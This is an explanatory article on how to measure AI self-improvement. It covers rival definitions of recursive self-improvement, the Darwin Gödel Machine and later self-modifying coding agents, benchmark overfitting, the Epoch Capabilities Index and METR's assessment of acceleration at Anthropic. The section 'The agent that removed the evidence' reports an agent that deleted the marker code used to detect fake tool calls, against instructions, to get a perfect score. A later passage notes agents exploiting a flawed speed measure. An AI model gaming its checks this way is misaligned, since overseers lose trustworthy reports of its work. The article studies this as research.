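# Which quantity should count as improvement when an AI modifies itself

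## What does it mean for an AI to improve itself, and what could be measured?

Self-improving AI is AI that helps make itself or its successors better. For decades the idea was mostly theoretical. Now AI agents, which are programs that work through a task in many steps with little human direction, rewrite parts of their own software. AI companies also use their newest models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. Whether a change is an improvement depends on what one measures. Researchers count test scores, the length of the tasks a system can finish, the computing it saves, the money it earns or the speed of research, and a single change can raise some of these and lower others.

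Most of these systems have a large language model at their core, a program that produces text, including computer code, in response to text. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine the output for any given input. Training sets the weights. A computer runs the model on examples or practice tasks and gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs score better. Training and running a model both use compute, the amount of calculation the chips perform. Researchers usually measure how good a model is by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

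### What can change

Self-modification is a lasting change that an AI system makes to its own code, tools, memory, weights or training process. A model that drafts, criticises and rewrites an answer has improved the answer, but the next user gets the same model as before. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), therefore counts a revision as improving the agent only if it alters something that later tasks can reuse. A self-modification also need not be an improvement. A 2015 classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, adopted in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), puts bare self-modification on the lowest of three levels. The example at that level is a computer virus that rewrites its own code without necessarily performing any better.

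The easiest part to change is the scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure. A scaffold might contain standing instructions, notes from earlier tasks and a rule that the model must run certain tests before it submits code. An agent with permission to edit its scaffold can change its own behaviour without changing the model. Self-modifying agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine work this way.

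A system changes its weights through more training. It can write its own practice problems and train on the solutions that pass an automatic check. This change is harder to inspect than an edited scaffold because it is made in numbers rather than readable instructions. It also raises the question of whether the result is still the same AI. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* separates an "easy" version, in which AIs replace human researchers and build other, better AIs, from a "hard" version, in which an AI rebuilds itself and keeps the same memories and goals.

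The research organisation as a whole, including its people, models, computers and working habits, can also improve. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, defines AI R&D as the scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, and its automation as any use of AI that accelerates this work. The report roughly divides the work between research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret unexpected results, and research engineers, who write code, monitor runs and fix what breaks. AI has so far taken over much more of the engineering than of the science. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026. People still chose the goals and checked the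 work, so human code review became a new bottleneck. A faster way to review code would therefore improve the organisation even if the model stayed the same.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. The self is fairly clear for an agent that edits its scaffold, but for a laboratory it has to include the staff. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) takes this broader view, treating recursive self-improvement as a property of the combined system of AI and research rather than of an isolated, fully autonomous agent.

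### Good's argument and the rival definitions

The classic statement of the idea is a 1965 essay by the mathematician I. J. Good, which defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

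The last step needs a premise that Good did not supply. Each machine might design a better one but add a smaller improvement than its predecessor did, so progress would continue but slow down. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) concludes from its models that Good's explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input, such as compute, runs short.

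Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s. Its core meaning is improvement in which each improved system helps to produce the next. Authors disagree about how strong that feedback has to be and how much human help it can involve. In a 2026 note, two researchers at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sorted current usage into three camps.

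The loosest definition of self-improvement, which the note attributes to Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and others, counts any case in which a model's capabilities help improve models. AI research met this definition long ago. Many other technologies have met an equivalent one, since engineers use existing computers to design new ones. Because the definition covers so much, it is of little use for forecasting.

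A stricter usage requires feedback strong enough for super-exponential growth. Growth is exponential when a quantity increases by a fixed percentage each year, such as 10%, and super-exponential when that percentage keeps rising. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert requires that the loop be closed, that each generation of models yield bigger gains than the last, and that friction not erode the process. He accepts that models are becoming central to their own development but expects friction to prevent the other conditions from being met, leaving progress closer to linear. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that even super-exponential growth need not send capabilities toward infinity at a finite date.

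Favaro and Clark reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for full autonomy, in which an AI system can design and develop its own successor without people. They wrote that AI had not reached that point. Their definition does not depend on speed. A laboratory without humans could work more slowly than one with them, a stage that the forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls "adequacy", and research could also speed up a great deal while humans still take part. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) records that Clark has since separated the two ideas into a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its own successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories compounds.

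The same laboratory can have recursive self-improvement under one of these definitions and lack it under another. The two METR researchers stopped using the term in a technical sense for that reason. They and their co-authors ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", which occurs when AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. This question is quantitative, so answering it requires first deciding how to measure capability.

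### Four questions for a measure

There are several ways to measure how capable an AI system is. A benchmark score is the share of a set of tasks that the system gets right. A capability index gives each model a single score, fitted to results on many benchmarks. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute newer methods need to reach the same capability. Effective compute multiplies that gain by the compute used for training, so a laboratory with twice the compute and methods three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. Economic output is the value of what people and firms produce with the help of AI, which may rise much more or much less than any test score. None of these is easy to track at the frontier, and Kinniment,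 Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

The rate of progress is the gain in capability per unit of calendar time, measured on a stated scale. The acceleration factor is the present rate divided by the rate in an earlier period. Neither can be inferred from a system's current level of capability, since a very capable system may be improving more slowly than a poor one.

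*How much of the rise did AI cause?* A laboratory may also speed up because it bought more chips, hired more people or had a good idea. Attribution is the attempt to separate AI's effect from these other causes. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the useful work researchers do in a given time. It helps answer the question but is not enough on its own, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

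METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that measuring acceleration is a different problem from identifying its cause. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace and, tentatively, that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase from 1 to 2, so without AI the pace would have been 1.2 times the previous one. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning. Attribution would be difficult even with full access, because nobody can run the same laboratory twice, once with AI and once without.

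*Has the system become better at improving?* The relevant quantity is the recursive gain, the increase in a system's ability to produce further improvements with resources held fixed. Even if both METR estimates are exactly right, they don't establish whether there has been any such gain, because AI could double a laboratory's pace once and hold it there for years, with no later model raising it further.

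Liu and colleagues make the distinction precise. They write the process of improvement, in slightly simplified notation, as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ, Φₖ)

where Xₖ is the thing under modification at version k, Φₖ is the feedback on how well it did, and Iₖ is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. If X gets better from version to version while I stays the same, the system improves, but its ability to improve does not. For the gain to be recursive, I has to get better as well. Yampolskiy's two upper levels, weak and strong recursive self-improvement, divide at the same place, and Zhang and colleagues find that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong one. Evidence on the point is scarce. Existing evaluations cover more and more parts of the loop, according to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, but do not yet identify how a gain in AI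 research ability affects the productivity of later AI development.

### An invented example

Suppose an agent edits its own scaffold so that it plans for longer and checks its work more often. In this made-up example, an attempt at a task before the edit uses 1 unit of compute and succeeds half the time, an average of 2 units per solved task. After the edit, an attempt uses 3 units and succeeds 60% of the time, an average of 5 units per solved task.

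| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 50% | 60% | Better |
| Cost per solved task | 2 units | 5 units | Worse |
| Time horizon | 4 hours | 5 hours | Better |
| Gain from the agent's next edit | 10 points | 6 points | Worse |

Somebody who needs as many correct answers as possible on a single attempt will prefer the new version. With a fixed budget and plenty of tasks, the old version is better because it solves about 150 tasks for 300 units, compared with about 60 for the new one. On a hundred tasks with one attempt each, the new version solves ten more and costs 200 units more, or 20 units per additional solution. Measured by economic value, the edit is worthwhile if a solved task is worth more than 20 units and there is no cheaper way to get it.

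Running the old version several times may well be cheaper, because it can make three attempts for the price of one by the new version. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, and the user can recognise a correct answer, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If the old version always fails on the same half of the tasks, three attempts still solve only 50%. The edit looks poor in the first case and useful in the second, even though the two versions' benchmark scores are the same in both cases. A fair comparison would give each version the same budget per task.

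The time horizon has grown by a quarter. How impressive that is depends on how long the agent took to find the edit. Anthropic estimates that this measure has recently doubled roughly every four months across leading models. At that pace, a 25% increase takes a little under six weeks, so the agent is ahead of the trend if it found its edit in a week but behind if it needed three months.

The shrinking gain from the next edit matters most for the long run. If the score started at 50% and every later edit added 60% as much as the one before, the gains would run 10, 6, 3.6 and so on, approaching a total of 25 points, so the score would never pass 75%. Some of the decline may be due to the remaining tasks, which are fewer and probably harder, rather than the agent's skill as an improver. Measured as a share of remaining failures, the gain falls less steeply, from 20% for the first edit (10 of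 50 points) to 15% for the next (6 of 40). To isolate the recursive gain, a researcher could give the old and new versions the same third program to improve, with the same budget, and compare the results.

The case also satisfies some of the rival definitions but not others. The loosest requires only feedback, which exists if the edited agent makes the next edit. A stricter definition requires super-exponential growth. The case fails that test if the two edits take equally long, because the score rises by 20% with the first edit (from 50 to 60) and by 10% with the second (from 60 to 66), so the growth rate is falling. The case also falls short of full autonomy. The agent changed its scaffold without help, but people trained the model inside it and chose the benchmark, and the agent has not built a successor.

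## Does a higher benchmark score show that a self-modified agent is better?

A higher score is good evidence that an agent has improved on the tasks in the test, if luck, tampering and extra spending do not explain the increase. We need separate evidence to show that the agent has improved at anything else. Researchers rely on scores anyway, because nobody knows how to prove in advance that a change to a practical AI system will help.

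### From proof to testing

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a self-improving program that would need no test. His 2003 paper *Gödel Machines* describes a computer that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has found a mathematical proof that the rewrite is useful. According to his overview *2006* (2007), the software starts with axioms about the hardware, the software itself and the environment. It also contains a utility function, a formula for what the machine should achieve. A proof searcher goes through pairs of candidate proofs and programs until it finds a proof that switching to the program will increase utility. The proof must also show that continuing to search for a different rewrite would be less useful, which is why Schmidhuber could call each rewrite globally optimal.

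Suppose a coding agent is about to add a tool that runs tests. No proof from known axioms can show whether the tool will help, because that depends on how a language model with billions of weights responds to it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent in another. They replaced the proof with an experiment, in which the agent makes the change and then takes a coding test. A score is weaker than a proof because it covers only a sample of tasks, and because the same agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on another.

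### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The system starts with one simple coding agent. In the main experiment, this agent was a fixed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. The system then runs the following cycle 80 times.

1. An archive holds every working version of the agent so far. At the start it contains only the original.
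2. The system draws a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few working children. An agent's weight in the draw is 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n), where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves 40% of tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.27, slightly more than one that solves 50% and has one child (0.25).
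3. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement. The parent writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two goes on to a total of 200.
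5. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

The last rule lets the system pass through bad versions on the way to good ones. The best agent from the SWE-bench run had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents. The agents could not change the rules of the cycle.

SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in six languages. The share of SWE-bench tasks the agent solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the small set of Polyglot tasks used during the search, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain nearly a third smaller. The original agent scored about the same on both sets, so the small set was not easier to begin with.

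Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. When the original agent made all the edits, the best result was 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on Polyglot. Without the archive, the results were 23.0% and 14.0%. A version that always chose the highest scorer as the parent reached 39.7% and 30.0%. An editor that never improved was therefore enough for 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench. The other 11 are evidence that self-improvement helped, but the full run also cost more, at about $22,000 over about two weeks, against $10,000 for each of the first two reduced versions. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the result there did not depend on one lucky run.

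### The agent that removed the evidence

In a separate experiment, a perfect score did not reflect any improvement. When its input was very long, Claude sometimes wrote a fake tool call with invented results, such as a report that all tests had passed. Zhang and colleagues gave the system the goal of stopping this. To detect the fake calls, they had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was copying the format without using the tool.

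One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two edits by deleting the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The check found no imitations because there were no markers left to copy, but the underlying problem remained. Another agent reduced the problem without tampering and scored 1.67, so a ranking by score would have put the tampering agent first. The tampering occurred even though the researchers had hidden the checking function from the agents, and it was more frequent when they left the function visible.

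### What systems reached in 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores are now mainly of historical interest. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, started from the same simple scaffold but used a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Before any self-modification, their agent solved 64% of a sample from SWE-bench Verified. The 2025 system had improved from 20% to 50% on the same benchmark by modifying itself. The samples differ, but the change of model seems to have added more than self-modification did.

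The ELITE system does not use test scores while improving itself. In each round, the agent proposes seven changes and builds each one separately from the same parent. The model then reads the resulting programs and combines the compatible parts into one new agent. Automatic checks establish only that the program runs. On 60 tasks from the newer SWE-bench Pro, ELITE's score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. With the same model and tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor that judges agents by their descendants, reached 88.3%. ELITE took 4.9 hours and about $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

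AIDE², from the company Weco AI, modifies an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to meet a target. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that AIDE² accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites in eight days, which raised the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final AIDE² agent also matched or beat the human-designed agent on four outside benchmarks. On a separate set of tasks, the share of cases in which the agent exploited a flawed speed measure fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected for this reduction.

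Both systems leave the model's weights unchanged. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model with 27 billion weights read and edit its own weights directly, without training. The best of eight sessions raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 unseen maths problems. Five sessions ended with no edit. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Smaller models did worse, and one with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

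The winning edit changed one type of setting throughout the network. After the edit, fewer answers reached the length limit, and the test counts unfinished answers as wrong. In one example, the unedited model repeated a sentence 549 times and never answered. So at least part of the gain comes from finishing more answers rather than from better mathematics, though this is still useful to anyone who needs an answer.

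A score for a whole edit can also hide harmful parts. In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues damaged one matrix, a block of weights, in a copy of the model and asked the intact model to repair it. The repair changed 20 matrices and raised the copy's accuracy from 0% to 33%. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55%. The other 19 changes had therefore lowered accuracy, even though the full repair scored higher than no repair on the model's own tests.

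### The luckiest of many variants

A search that tries many variants and keeps the top scorer will tend to keep a lucky one. Suppose 40 variants are no better than the original agent, and each attempts 60 tasks, with a 20% chance of solving any given one. The scores will average 20%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points (√(0.2 × 0.8 / 60) = 0.052). The best of the 40 will score about 32% on average, an apparent gain of 12 points even though no variant has improved. These numbers are close to those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, since about half of its 80 SWE-bench variants could still edit code. Real agents tend to solve the same easy tasks each time, so their scores vary somewhat less.

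Testing on new tasks removes this bias. The winner in the example would average 20% again on 140 new tasks alone. The Darwin Gödel Machine's longer test combines 140 new tasks with the 60 old ones, so the winner would average about 23.5%, which still includes a little of the bias.

Luck cannot plausibly explain a rise from 20% to 50%, because the standard error of a 50% score on 200 tasks is only about 3.5 points. Small steps are much harder to verify. If two agents solve about half of their tasks and take separate tests, each needs about 5,000 tasks for a 2-point difference to equal two standard errors. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's price of $350 for 60 tasks, that would cost about $29,000 per agent. Giving both agents the same tasks reduces the number needed. Fan and colleagues tested the edited and unedited models on the same problems, with eight answers to each problem.

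Repeated runs average out the agent's randomness, but they cannot correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks, and repeating an entire search takes a lot of compute. AIDE² averages several runs per task, yet Srikanth and colleagues consider grade differences of 0.004 to 0.007 small compared with the variation between runs. Its seven accepted rewrites added only about 0.011 each, so the outside benchmarks support the total gain better than they support any single step. A rewrite accepted because of a lucky score can also mislead the rest of the search, because every later rewrite builds on it. AIDE² wrote itself a safeguard against such scores, but when the researchers replayed it on later runs, it had never changed which solution the agent chose.

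### Overfitting to the test

An overfitted agent is better at the test tasks and will score well on them every time, but the improvement does not carry over to other work. The clearest evidence comes from Ren and colleagues, who took agents developed on SWE-bench Pro and tested them on two other benchmarks. The table gives the change in score from the starting agent, in percentage points, for runs using DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

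| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | +26.7 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | +28.3 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| ELITE | +25.6 | +9.3 | +5.3 |
| ELITE, changed to keep the top scorer | +31.7 | +6.0 | −2.0 |

The first two systems used scores on the same 60 Pro tasks to guide their search, and almost none of their gain carried over. The last row fits this pattern, with the highest score on the selection benchmark and a loss on Polyglot, though it comes from a single run. ELITE never used its Pro scores and still gained far more there than elsewhere, which overfitting does not explain. The starting agent probably had more room to improve on those tasks.

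The problem also varies from run to run. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent gained 6 points on Verified and nothing on Polyglot, whereas in the original 2025 experiments, an agent developed on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%. A scaffold can also fit one model too closely. The agent developed on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini gained 16.5 points with that model but little more than 1 point with either of two Claude models.

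The usual remedy is to keep some tasks out of the search. AIDE² shows its agent one score and uses a second, hidden score to decide whether to keep a rewrite. About a quarter of the rewrites it rejected had beaten the current agent on the visible score, so the hidden score changed which rewrites were kept. But after 99 candidates, the search had selected on the hidden score too, so the four outside benchmarks were necessary.

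Another approach is to restrict the changes an agent can make to itself. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview in a Chinese technology outlet, describes RRSI, a method that limits the size of each change and uses a critic to flag edits aimed at a particular test. Compared with unrestricted search, RRSI gained up to 6.0 points on the tasks it optimised and up to 4.3 on others.

Held-out tasks reveal overfitting only to features that they do not share with the original tasks. A held-out set of Python repairs, for example, cannot reveal that an agent has become worse at Rust. New tasks would not have exposed the agent that deleted the markers either, because the same broken check would have passed it on all of them. Solving that problem requires a scoring program that the agent cannot tamper with.

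### Saturation

As scores approach 100%, a test leaves less room for a better agent to score higher. The top-scorer version of ELITE solved 55 of its 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, so a better version could solve at most five more. AIDE²'s results on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, may reflect the same problem. The improved scaffold clearly helped Gemini 3 Flash, but with the stronger Claude Fable 5 the difference was within one standard error. Either the test had little room left for improvement or the stronger model needed less help from its scaffold, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

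One remedy is to report the share of failures removed, as in the earlier invented example. ELITE removed 64% of the starting agent's failures on SWE-bench Pro. This measure makes late gains easier to see, but it doesn't reduce the noise in a result that depends on five tasks. Some of the remaining failures may also come from flaws in the test. People created SWE-bench Verified because the original benchmark included unsolvable tasks that had to be filtered out.

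Harder tests stay useful for longer, but some agents already score close to the limit on SWE-bench Pro, which was released only in 2025. Replacing a benchmark also means that new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Indices that combine many benchmarks are meant to make such comparisons possible.

### Paying for a higher score

An agent can also raise its score by using more computation on each task, as the invented agent did. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats changes to a system's state and extra computation as two routes to improvement. A self-edit can combine them by adding a lasting instruction to use more computation. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents learned to make several attempts at a task and have another model choose the best. Its better agents cost more to run than the original, although some expensive agents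 performed worse than cheaper ones.

Matched budgets deal with this fairly well. AIDE² gives every version the same number of dollars per task to cover both model use and running its solutions, so a version can score higher only by using the money better. The final agent did this partly by shortening its prompts, which by the end of a run were 7 to 50 times smaller than the original agent's. Shorter prompts leave money for more attempts, but the extra attempts don't explain the whole gain. The score also rose from 15.0% to 19.9% on FML-Bench, which limited the agent to 100 steps instead of a sum of money.

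A benchmark result at one budget may not hold at another, and a fixed dollar budget buys more computation when prices fall. A per-task budget also leaves out the cost of finding the improvement. If a $22,000 search saved $1 per task, it would pay for itself only after 22,000 tasks.

### Why researchers still use scores

A single test is cheap, and a program can grade it without human judgement. Running 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini cost Zhang and colleagues about $5. Other researchers can repeat the test, and two very different agents can attempt the same tasks, which let Weco compare a week of automated search with two years of work by its staff. The cost adds up when a search needs hundreds of tests. In one study that Huxiu cites, checking accounted for between 74.8% and 93.6% of the total cost.

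Alternatives to benchmark scores have not made them unnecessary. Ren and colleagues tried having a model read seven variants and choose one without testing them. The chosen agents averaged 71.8% across the three benchmarks, compared with 74.6% for agents chosen by test score, though each figure comes from one run. ELITE did better than both by combining variants, at 76.1%, but its makers needed benchmarks to find that out. In the run they examined most closely, two of the five updates ELITE accepted made the agent worse, which they discovered only by testing it afterwards.

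## Can many benchmarks be combined to show that progress has sped up?

Researchers can combine many benchmarks to show that progress has sped up, within limits. They place the results on one scale, draw a trend line through the scores and check whether the line has become steeper. On such a scale, the best AI models began to improve faster in 2024, and Anthropic's models did so in late 2025. The size of the change depends on assumptions that cannot be checked against the scores, and a steeper line does not show whether AI caused the speed-up.

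### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-known scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), run by the research group Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method from one that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets a number for its ability, and each benchmark gets a number for its difficulty on the same scale. The further a model's ability exceeds a benchmark's difficulty, the higher its expected score:

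expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability (its ECI) and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise as ability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

Two invented benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. The easy one has a difficulty of 130 and the hard one 160.

| Model's ability | Expected score on the easy benchmark | Expected score on the hard benchmark |
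|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 5% |
| 140 | 73% | 12% |
| 150 | 88% | 27% |
| 160 | 95% | 50% |
| 170 | 98% | 73% |

The easy benchmark separates the weaker models well, but between 160 and 170 its score rises by only 3 percentage points, while the hard benchmark's score rises by 23. An index that includes both can therefore keep measuring progress after the easy one is saturated. Real benchmarks also differ in slope. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

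In practice, researchers start with the scores and search for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that come closest to reproducing them. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models were tested on both models' benchmarks or a longer chain of shared benchmarks connects them.

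The current version of the index also includes a range of plausible values for each model. In one edition, Epoch AI put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. That range is about as wide as six months of progress at the recent pace, so the index is much better at showing a trend over several years than at ranking two models released in the same month.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model's abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than expected from its overall ability, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. So a company that concentrates on coding will appear to progress faster on an index with many coding tests.

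### What a point means

Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale. A score of 150 means little on its own, so Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert an ECI score into an expected score on each benchmark.

Points are equal steps in the sense that each extra point multiplies the odds of success on any one benchmark (the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks) by the same factor. In the table above, 10 points multiply the odds by about 2.7, whether the benchmark score goes from 50% to 73% or from 88% to 95%.

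But the equality comes from the choice of curve. The scores mostly determine which of two models is better, and the formula determines how far apart they are. A logistic curve is right if the difficulties of the tasks on each benchmark follow a particular bell-shaped distribution. If the harder benchmarks have a different mix of tasks, the same rise in score could reflect a larger or smaller gain in ability. One could stretch the upper part of the scale, change the curves to match and predict exactly the same scores.

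Suppose three models, released a year apart, have ability scores of 130, 140 and 150, so progress looks constant. If the scale is stretched so that the second gap counts as 15 points instead of 10, progress appears to have sped up by half, even though the models solve the same tasks.

Ho and colleagues partly check their scale by comparing it with the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. Differences in ability on the scale account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, so equal steps on the scale correspond to roughly equal multiples of task length. This makes the scale's spacing less arbitrary, but only if each doubling of task length counts as an equal amount of progress.

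### Comparing two slopes

The usual way to measure acceleration is to fit a line in two straight pieces that meet at a break:

C(t) = a + b₁t before the break at t₀

C(t) = a + b₁t₀ + b₂(t − t₀) after it

If the rate of progress is b₁ points per year before the break and b₂ afterwards, the acceleration factor is b₂/b₁. Moving the zero or changing the size of a point does not affect this ratio, so ratios from different indices can be compared. However, the ratio changes if the scale is stretched unevenly, as the example of the three models shows.

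The ratio also depends on the earlier pace. A pace of 30 points a year is an acceleration of 2 if the earlier pace was 15, but only 1.5 if it was 20. A slow early period can make ordinary later progress look like a large acceleration.

A one-time jump can at first look like a lasting change of pace. Suppose a laboratory gains 10 points a year, suddenly gains an extra 5 and then goes back to 10 a year. Six months after the jump, it has gained 10 points including the jump, which is a pace of 20 a year and an apparent acceleration of 2. Two years after the jump, it has gained 25 points, or 12.5 a year, and the apparent acceleration has fallen to 1.25. We can tell a jump from a lasting change only once later models have been scored. The two-piece line also fits a gradual acceleration poorly, which is why Epoch AI describes the single break as a simplification.

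### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Time horizons also grew 40% faster from October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Companies train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, so the April date can only be approximate.

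A more thorough analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compared eight possible trends on each of four measures of capability. The trends ranged from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each one to early scores, checked how well it predicted the next six months of scores, then added more data and repeated the test.

On three of the measures (the ECI, the time horizon and an index of maths tests), two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted the scores best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep getting steeper predicted the scores almost as well. The data therefore show that progress sped up, but not whether it sped up once or is still speeding up. Only continuing acceleration would look like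 the feedback loop in theories of an intelligence explosion.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for such conditions. The data from before reasoning models also covers only about a year, which may be too little to detect a change. The three measures that did show acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on tasks without a clear answer may not have sped up as much.

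### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, from public and internal benchmarks. AECI points are not comparable with public ECI points. According to the forecasting article *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic's models followed a straight line on the AECI until Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above that line.

How much this sped up the trend depends on where one puts the break. With the break at an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With a later break the ratio is 4.28, because the second piece of the line covers nearly the same rise in less time. Since moving the break by one or two models more than doubles the ratio, it mostly measures the jump and is a poor guide to the pace to expect afterwards.

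Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than AI help. Its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about 1 point above the old trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. This suggested that something specific to Mythos had caused the jump. But Mythos was a new, larger model family, so a smaller Opus model would probably have scored lower even if research across the company had sped up. Settling the question required more models, and by the autumn Anthropic had several unreleased ones.

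### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment, which put Anthropic's pace at about twice its earlier level, drew on those unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

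METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's contributions. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

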